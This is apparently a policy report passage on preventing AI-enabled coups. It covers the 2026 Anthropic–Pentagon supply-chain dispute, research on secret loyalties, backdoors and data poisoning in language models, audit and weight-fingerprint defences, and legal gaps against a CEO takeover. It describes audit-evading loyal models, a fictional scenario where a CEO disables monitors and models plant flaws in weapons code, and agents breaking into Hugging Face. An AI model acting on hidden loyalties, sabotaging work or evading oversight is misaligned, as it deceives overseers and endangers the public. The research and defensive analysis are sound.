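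That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

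Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable but said that the department had other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

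The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, but the following morning his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

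Hegseth had made the two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the other. It weighed the limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

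On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could use a law against saboteurs to punish a critic.

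The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

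Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the statutes' wording. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a system. Katsas and Rao held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, she argued that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

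The two courts also gave the evidence different weight. Lin's order describes a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These details make deliberate sabotage look unlikely, but they are less reassuring to a commander who needs to know in advance whether a model will do what he asks.

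On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch.

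### Company limits and company vetoes

Neither of Anthropic's two bans mentions coups, but they cover tools a plotter would want. They are harder for a president to remove than Directive 3000.09, since he can't rewrite a company's contract alone. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails. Even a limit the company can't enforce may be useful if a demand to remove it alerts others. Forethought credits the dispute over the bans with drawing Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

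The bans were, however, a weak direct barrier to a coup. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or stop a forbidden use by technical means, so a plotter could have broken the contract. Other vendors were also willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so a limit that only one company insists on may just send the contract to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own deal at about the time the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic.

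Giving companies more control would create another risk, because their executives are unelected and might attempt a coup themselves. An executive who could switch off an army's AI during a crisis could decide which side won. A company could also change its terms to please investors or a favored politician. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon on narrower grounds. Its response by Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

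How a company applies its limits therefore matters as much as what the limits are. The military can plan around a fixed term known before signing, or choose another supplier, but a company that decides case by case during an operation has something much closer to a veto. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. If that account is accurate, the offer made the terms more flexible but also gave the company more power. Amodei maintained that the company had never tried to limit the military's use of Claude ad hoc.

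Longview wants research on red lines for what companies supply to governments, with triggers that the public can see. Such limits would be safest if they applied to every vendor and gave none of them a remote switch. Congress could go further and write the two bans into law. This would answer the complaint that a private company was making public policy, and it would prevent a president from removing the bans by changing suppliers.

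Refusals trained into a model need separate protection. Katsas counted Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the risk, and his reasoning might extend to a model trained to refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon could reply that it asks only for lawful uses, but its lawyers would usually be the first to decide what is lawful. Congress could amend the supply-chain statutes to bar agencies from excluding a vendor because its model refuses to help with any of a short list of acts, starting with the use of force to stop Congress from meeting.

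## Detecting and preventing hidden loyalties in AI systems

A rule that stops an AI model from helping with a coup is useless if someone has secretly trained the model to make an exception for the plotter. Nobody can yet check reliably for such exceptions. Researchers have tested the available methods on small models built with hidden loyalties, and auditors who could only question the models almost never found anything. Access to training data and to a model's inner workings can improve their chances. For now, making secret tampering difficult is probably easier than finding a loyalty in a finished model.

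### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

An AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorized changes to its behavior. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) borrow the term from computer security in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The word "secret" matters because a chief executive may have full authority to change the company's model, so a ban on unauthorized changes alone might not cover a loyalty that the executive ordered.

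Tampering can make a model favor someone's interests in several ways. Systematic bias is a slant across a whole subject, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, and evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking political questions. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or a visual marker on a battlefield, and then misbehaves. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, because it looks for chances to help one actor and adapts to the situation. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that models were not yet intelligent and independent enough to scheme on someone's behalf, but expected that this could change soon.

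*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a wider definition that includes loyalties with a trigger. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that the position paper places loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth ranges from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to the model's own assessment of every situation. Action breadth ranges from one fixed act to whatever the model predicts will help. The examples in this table are invented.

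| | One fixed act | Acts the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A drone fleet shuts down when it receives a code word | Once a general declares an emergency, a military adviser gives whatever advice helps him |
| **Any suitable occasion** | An analyst model omits a minister's name from any report that could incriminate him | A research model looks for ways to help its company's head in every task |

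Even the narrowest hidden loyalty could help a plotter, but one that passes through several generations of models, as in Forethought's scenario, would probably have to be broad on both scales. Kwon and his co-authors think defenders have one advantage because a loyalty always has a beneficiary. Auditors can test whether a model favors a particular person over similar people, whereas a misaligned model's goal could be almost anything.

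### What the experiments found

In the best-known early experiment, in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. This backdoor had no beneficiary. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that simple attempts to remove it failed and instead led the models to hide their reasoning. The experiment showed that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

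In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had one group train a model with a hidden objective and separate teams try to find it without knowing what it was. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This is the main evidence for giving auditors deep access, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison does not show how much each helped.

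*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, complicates the result. The team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties. They had an AI agent investigate each model with different tools and make ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, even the best tools often gave little or no advantage.

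The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. The human auditors may have benefited most from searching the training data, which none of the *AuditBench* tools let the agent do. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that sometimes made poor use of the evidence its tools produced. A stronger auditor might gain more from the same access.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models loyal to a specific person. They trained three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to favor one politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help the politician. They did this in about 70 percent of test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about other politicians. Otherwise they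 behaved like normal assistants.

The researchers then varied how much the auditors knew. Auditors who knew only that models can have secret loyalties detected nothing with any of five fixed tests. Telling them which situation activated the loyalty didn't help. When they knew the politician's name instead, the most successful test, direct questioning, worked at most 17 percent of the time. An automated auditor called Petri did no better until it had both the name and the situation. Even then, one model that hadn't been trained to have the loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, so an auditor could easily have wrongly concluded that it had one.

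Each fixed test used only 30 responses per model, so a test that found nothing could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10 percent. The models were also small, and the auditors could not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger note that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity have detected sleeper agents, so deeper access might have helped here too. On the other hand, this loyalty was narrow and its effects were blatant. A model that quietly left evidence out of briefings would probably be harder to catch than one that encouraged violence.

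The nearest thing to a real case of secret loyalty is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views (MacRumors, *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 2025). Willison reproduced the behavior on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). xAI said that when asked what it thought, the model inferred that it should agree with Musk or the company, and xAI changed the model's instructions (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). There is no evidence that anyone intended this, so it does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty. The behavior was easy to spot because Grok displayed its searches and its reasoning, which included considering Musk's views. It might have gone unnoticed for much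 longer in a model that didn't display its reasoning.

### Protecting the training process

Banerjee and Aarne start with infrastructure security, which is meant to prevent tampering. They want developers to limit who can change training data, store the data so that nobody can overwrite it, and log every change. Several people should have to approve a change to the data or the release of a new model. Developers can also plant known bad samples to check that nobody has weakened the filters that screen the data.

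These measures would obstruct a lone engineer or a foreign spy but are weaker against a chief executive, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A chief executive could also dismiss anyone who refuses to approve a change, unless those employees have their own legal duties and protections. The measures also slow research, so companies in a close race have a reason to skip them.

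Data auditing means checking a model's training data for tampering. This is difficult because an attacker may need to tamper with only a tiny share of the data. In one published experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poisoned documents, an attacker could still succeed by planting a thousand times as many, which would be about 0.0003 percent of the training text of a very large model. A stricter filter would discard more good data. Other researchers have produced poisoned data that an AI judge failed to detect even when they told it exactly how the attack worked.

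A hidden loyalty may leave more poisoned training data to find than a simple backdoor does. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to train a fixed backdoor but about 60,000 conversations to train their loyalty. They had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that the monitor rated most suspicious were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, only one of the top three was poisoned. If the monitor flagged three in every 100 of a million conversations with that same accuracy, reviewers would have 30,000 to read, of which 20,000 would be harmless. A large company could handle that much work, and a cluster of flagged conversations about the same politician would stand out.

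Model auditing means examining the system itself, through its answers or its internals. Banerjee and Aarne want automated tests of both at every stage of training, because a difference between two stages is easier to investigate than a finished model. They acknowledge that thoroughly auditing models with hundreds of billions of parameters is expensive and that attackers will adapt to each new method. Their fourth approach, AI control, is to assume that a model may be compromised and limit the damage by monitoring it, isolating it and restricting what it can do.

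### A registry of weight fingerprints

Even a perfect audit would be of little use if someone replaced the model afterwards. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes how a provider could deploy a different model from the one an auditor correctly certified, and users would have no way to tell.

A fingerprint, or hash, can close the gap. It is a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. A draft internet standard by Sharif would have developers sign one hash of the weights and another covering every document in the training data. A useful registry entry would also include the date, the people who approved the release and the audit the model passed.

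Suppose an army buys a model that auditors finish testing in March. The auditors calculate the fingerprint of its weights and send it to a registry that neither the army nor the developer controls. Every night the army's data centers calculate the fingerprint of the weights they are running and compare it with the registered one. If a technician loads altered weights in June, that night's fingerprint won't match, and the registry will alert the auditors.

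This works only if the technician can't fake the nightly result, so Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have secure hardware do the check. Legitimate updates also change the fingerprint, so a developer that updates its model every two weeks would register 26 versions a year, each needing at least some new testing. *Safety cases we can check together*, a proposal from someone who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, would also make the fingerprint part of the model's public name, seal complete records of the tests before release, and hold a copy of the model in escrow so that outsiders could check those records later.

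Suppose the developer's chief executive had a loyalty trained into the model in January. The fingerprint from 1 March would then belong to the disloyal model, so the nightly check would find a match for as long as the army used that model. Officials might trust the model more because it keeps passing the check. Sharif's draft explicitly excludes verification of behavior.

Registering fingerprints throughout training would help investigators find out when a loyalty entered the model, but only if the developer also kept the weights from each stage. One copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes, while saving one every 1,000 steps would take only 200. An auditor could then rerun selected stretches of training and check whether the results matched the saved copies. *ReplayAudit*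 (2026) develops a method of this kind for companies that pay someone else to adapt a model. Replaying would expose training steps that did not follow the record, but not poisoned data that the developer had faithfully recorded, because the same data would produce the same disloyal model.

A fingerprint of the weights would also miss a change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In May 2025, someone at xAI bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's prompt to dictate its response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The weights could have stayed the same. xAI responded by publishing its prompts. A registry could include a fingerprint of each prompt, which would let a government detect changes while keeping the text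 confidential.

### Independent audits with deep access

A registry can't show whether the original model was loyal, so someone has to examine the model before its fingerprint is recorded. Outside auditors today often get little access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the investigators could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation under those terms would have little chance of finding a loyalty that the company's leaders had planted.

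More access does not always produce a better audit. Goyal et al. simulated three kinds of audit while varying the access, data and computing power available. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a model's real answers. For detecting lies by language models, initial access to the model's internals gave most of the benefit. When the auditing system faced kinds of lies it had not seen before, more access did not always help, but more computing power did. None of the audits tested for hidden loyalties, but the results suggest that a contract promising auditors "full access" should also promise them enough data, computing power and time.

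Companies reasonably object that an auditor with deep access could leak or steal the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven categories of risk, including theft, manipulation of the model and stolen credentials. Google, which has an interest in how much access auditors get, supported the work. The paper recommends giving each auditor only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. For loyalty audits, it would also make sense to let auditors read and test the weights but never change them, since someone could bribe an auditor to plant a loyalty.

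Deep access would let auditors use the advantage that Kwon and his colleagues identify. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing a list of possible beneficiaries in a range of situations and comparing the results. With 50 beneficiaries, 100 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, an audit would involve 100,000 conversations. At an assumed $5 per conversation, it would cost $500,000, which a government could easily afford for a model that runs part of its army, although Lamerton and Roger call a broad search of this kind computationally prohibitive. Thinking of the right situations is a harder problem than the cost, because auditors have no list of the moments when a model might help a president, general or chief executive, whereas the list of such people is fairly short.

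### Buying from several suppliers

Governments can reduce their dependence on any single audit by buying models from several developers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that officials could then use different models to check one another's work. The protection this provides depends heavily on how the government uses the models. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5 percent chance of delivering a disloyal model. If an action requires two of the three models to agree, the chance that disloyal models have a majority is about 0.7 percent. But if each model runs a third of the army, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 14 percent. Dividing the army would still limit how much force one plotter could control.

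The suppliers may not be independent either. Several developers could train on the same poisoned public data, and a president could pressure all of them at once. Two disloyal models with the same beneficiary might approve each other's work. Buying from several suppliers also offers much less protection if one developer's models get far ahead of the others.

### Who should check the government's models

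IAPS would give most of the government's share of the work to the executive branch. It wants intelligence agencies to test developers' security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards, and the Department of Homeland Security to run a center where companies and agencies share information about threats. It also proposes new government research programs on detecting tampering. These agencies have experience with foreign spies, whom Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely attackers.

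This arrangement has a weakness in preventing coups because all these agencies answer to the president. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that they have good reason to look for loyalties to China or to a technology company, but little reason to look for loyalties to the people who run the government. The executive branch also has great power over developers through contracts, export licenses for chips and antitrust enforcement, so a company might tilt its model toward an administration without being asked.

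The foundation therefore proposes that Congress create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office or in a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would have legal authority to test government models and the commercial models that many officials use. It would check that the models are loyal to the law over any official, report to Congress and publish what it could. Until then, the foundation wants nonprofits and independent researchers to begin auditing commercial models. Most of them can only query a model, and auditors with only that access failed in the experiments by Marks and by Lamerton and Roger. Their audits might find a crude bias, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. The audits could still make auditing an established practice, so that a later decision to shut auditors out would attract attention. Developers might welcome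 audits, because a company under pressure to insert a loyalty could reply that auditors would probably find it.

Any of these plans could turn into state control over how companies train AI. The foundation warns that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets a government verify a model also lets it influence the model. An administration could call answers it dislikes evidence of tampering and withhold contracts until the developer retrained the model. The foundation notes that officials in the Biden White House pressed social media companies to remove posts. Two lower courts found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was constitutional. IAPS's plan could also become more coercive, because its security exercises would start as voluntary but could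 be mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. The intelligence agencies would then know a great deal about how to break into the systems that train the country's most capable models.

The danger is greatest when the government judges political bias. Banerjee and Aarne warn that such assessments are easily politicized because people disagree about what is neutral. Testing for a loyalty requires less judgment. An auditor can change only the name of the person a request would benefit and see whether the model's behavior changes. Lamerton and Roger did this with four other politicians. In one set of tests, their model showed loyal behavior 18 percent of the time for its chosen politician and 4 to 8 percent of the time for the others. Such a difference doesn't prove tampering, since real politicians have different records, but it gives investigators something specific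 to explain.

A fingerprint registry carries little risk of state control, because a hash reveals nothing about a model's opinions. Audits need firmer limits. Congress could let auditors report undisclosed favoritism toward a person or organization but forbid them to prescribe what a model should say or how a company should train it. An agency would have to stop using a model with a confirmed hidden loyalty until the developer fixed it. That power could be abused, so it would be safer to require a second, independent team to reproduce the finding first.

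## Law against company insiders taking control of AI models

If auditors found a hidden loyalty in a model, prosecutors would still need a law to use against whoever put it there. American prosecutors have several that fit a spy or a rogue engineer. They have much less to use against a chief executive, because most of these laws punish people for acting without the company's permission, which the chief executive usually gives. The newest laws on frontier AI mostly share this weakness.

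### A chief executive who quietly takes control

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario that makes a good test case. It begins in 2027 at OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the world in AI. AI systems already do most of its research. The chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside, and he has private access to a model that refuses no requests and keeps no logs. He tells a few compliant employees that he is running a confidential investigation into spies, and they give him the access he lacks. With some monitoring switched off, his AI systems train a hidden loyalty to him into the company's next model, which passes it on to its successor.

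Soon afterwards, the president puts a government oversight committee in charge of the company and the chief executive loses his special access, but by then the model is already working for him. In 2028 it helps persuade the government to merge the rival American projects into OpenBrain. The rivals insist on auditing the model and find nothing. The military later asks the model to develop AI for autonomous weapons, and it leaves hidden flaws in the code. A politician close to the chief executive wins the presidency and makes him an adviser. Elected officials stay in office but defer to the chief executive, so he never needs to stage an open coup.

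Members of the project guess that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator is between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. The scenario assumes that developers can reliably give AI the goals they want while nobody can reliably check those goals, and the project admits that these two assumptions are in tension. The scenario is still useful for testing the law because it consists largely of things a chief executive is normally allowed to do, such as asking for access, ordering a confidential investigation and lobbying the government.

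### What existing law covers

Officers owe their company a duty of loyalty under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. A chief executive who secretly trained the company's main product to serve him personally would be in flagrant breach of that duty. The board could dismiss him and sue. If it refused, shareholders could sue on the company's behalf through a derivative suit.

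Directors can also be liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious risks. Such claims are hard to win, but in 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, who had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. An AI developer's directors might face a similar suit if they had no way of learning who could alter its models.

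Enforcing these laws depends on somebody discovering the wrongdoing. Shareholders who want to inspect a company's records to investigate wrongdoing must first show a credible basis for suspecting it, and OpenBrain's shareholders have none. A founder who controls most of the votes could also replace the board before the directors could act.

Computer-misuse law looks more promising because the chief executive tampers with computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had taken money to search a license-plate database. He was entitled to use the database, so his corrupt purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. The chief executive could make the same argument if he misused permissions he already held. Prosecutors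 could reply that he obtained some of them by lying, but he might answer that he had the authority to demand them anyway.

Another part of the same law makes it a crime to send commands that intentionally cause damage without authorization, and damage includes impairing the integrity of a program or data. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an administrator who deleted his employer's backups. His job gave him full access to the system, but nobody had authorized the damage. Switching off monitors and corrupting a model might also violate this provision. The case would depend on whether a chief executive can authorize damage to his own company's systems. A written company rule that only the board could approve such changes would make the prosecutors' case much stronger.

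Trade-secret law protects a company against people who take its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. The same law would probably apply to an executive who copied a model's weights to a private server. But OpenBrain's chief executive changes the weights without moving them, so the company still has its secrets.

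Fraud law can apply when the government buys the model. Under the False Claims Act, a seller who knowingly deceives the government to get paid owes up to three times the damage. Private citizens who know of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, which gives an engineer a reason to come forward. The Supreme Court has required that the deception matter to the government's decision to pay. Agencies could make that easier to prove by having every seller certify that its model has no undisclosed loyalties. Adding the hidden flaws to the weapons software might also violate a law against deliberately making defective defense material, but prosecutors would have to prove that the chief executive intended the flaws, and the AI system may have added them without being told to.

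A charge of seditious conspiracy probably wouldn't apply, because it requires two or more people to agree to use force to overthrow the government or oppose its authority. The chief executive plans the takeover with AI systems, which are not legally people, and the employees who help him don't know what they are helping with. He also never uses force. If he later turned the army's weapons on the government, he would commit many crimes, but by then prosecutors might be unable to stop him.

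Even a strong federal case could fail for political reasons. The attorney general answers to the president, who by the end of the scenario is an ally of the company's chief executive and could pardon him. Stewart Rhodes, leader of the Oath Keepers militia, was sentenced in 2023 to 18 years for seditious conspiracy over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and President Trump commuted the sentence in January 2025. State prosecutors would be harder to stop, since states have their own computer-crime and fraud laws and a president can't pardon state offenses.

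### What the new frontier-AI laws add

Existing law mostly applies after someone discovers harm. Frontier-AI laws require developers to look for danger earlier, which should make them useful against a plot that begins inside a company. California's SB 53, the first such law in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says the framework must explain how developers secure unreleased weights and govern the internal use of their models. The framework must also address unauthorized changes to weights, whether by insiders or outsiders.

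The chief executive would again say that his changes were authorized. The law also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident of certain kinds, and a quiet seizure of power may not cause harm on that scale.

Developers must send California's emergency-services office summaries of the risks they find in internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public, but legislators removed these assessments from the disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Outsiders can still compare a company's published promises with its visible conduct, but only for models they know about. In February a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a model, and OpenAI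 denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version adopts some of California's key definitions and gives rulemaking power to a new office in New York's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to follow the frameworks they publish, as Davis Polk notes. Legislators dropped the outside audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

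The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Signatories agree to guard against insider threats with measures such as background checks and tight control of access to model weights, but the chief executive usually decides whether staff follow such measures. Under the code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other risks too, but nothing specifically directs them to consider a seizure of power by their own leaders.

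The Act also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an AI system that builds the next commercial model is essential to that product, but OpenBrain could reply that the system is a research tool.

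The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further on internal use than any of these laws. Every three months, large developers would have to report the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. They would also have to pay for a yearly independent audit, including an assessment of their internal controls. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organization to assess their safeguards continuously and send its reports to the company and a new Commerce Department official at the same time.

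OpenBrain's chief executive would have to deceive these outsiders, but he might not have to report what he had done. Developers would have to report unauthorized access or changes to weights within 72 hours, but he would again claim that the change was authorized. They would also have to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. OpenBrain's model would fit that description if "developer" means the company rather than its boss, as the bill's definition implies. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does. The bill excludes lawful federal activity from that definition, so it would offer little protection against a president who wanted loyal AI.

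| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Models used only inside the company | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Covered; risk summaries are confidential | Covers changes by insiders if unauthorized |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Probably covered, on California's pattern | No specific safeguard apparent |
| EU AI Act and code | In force; the code is voluntary | Mostly excluded | Covers insider threats in general |
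| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted | Covered, with outside assessment | Covers unauthorized changes; outsiders review internal controls |

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action after the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. In August a Democratic cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it became law, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's and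 New York's laws among those the act would override.

### Controls that would bind a chief executive

Forethought argues that a developer's security must work even against its most senior insiders. OpenBrain's chief executive had an unrestricted model, broad permissions and the ability to have monitors switched off. A company could take away each of these. It could avoid building models without guardrails, or let staff use them only through a system that logs every request. It could also require several people to approve any change to the weights or the monitors, and have separate human teams control different stages of training, even after AI does most of the work. The AI Futures Project adds that no single person or AI system should understand the whole monitoring system, since an AI that understood all of it advised OpenBrain's chief executive on its weak points.

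Approval by several people need not take much time if few actions require it. If a developer receives 30 requests a week to alter its main model or switch off a monitor, and two reviewers each spend an hour on every request, the reviews take 60 hours a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The delay to research would probably be a greater burden than the reviewers' time. Researchers also retrain experimental models constantly, and Forethought concedes that nobody yet knows how to stop this routine work from producing a model that ignores its rules. A sensible compromise would let researchers alter small experimental copies freely but require approval before they use any altered model in the company's research systems or to train its successor.

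To stop the chief executive from replacing approvers who refuse him, the company could let only the board remove them and have the head of security report to the board. Forethought also proposes that a separate team try to plant a loyalty in a model under realistic conditions. To cover the threat from the chief executive, the team should include someone with the chief executive's permissions.

Boards may be too weak to stop insiders from taking control. In an early email to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned against a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. OpenAI ended up under the control of a nonprofit board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within five days, after investors objected and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Nobody had accused Altman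 of planning a coup, and the employees may well have been right about the dismissal. But the episode shows that a board with the legal power to remove a popular chief executive may be unable to do so if the staff side with him. A board would be in a stronger position if it had evidence to show the staff, such as logs that the chief executive can't edit.

Outside auditors could examine those logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, including the models they use internally. Auditors would have access to records of decisions, interviews with staff and data on how the company uses its computing power. The computing data would be especially useful for detecting a secret training run, because the run would need chips that the company's plans do not account for.

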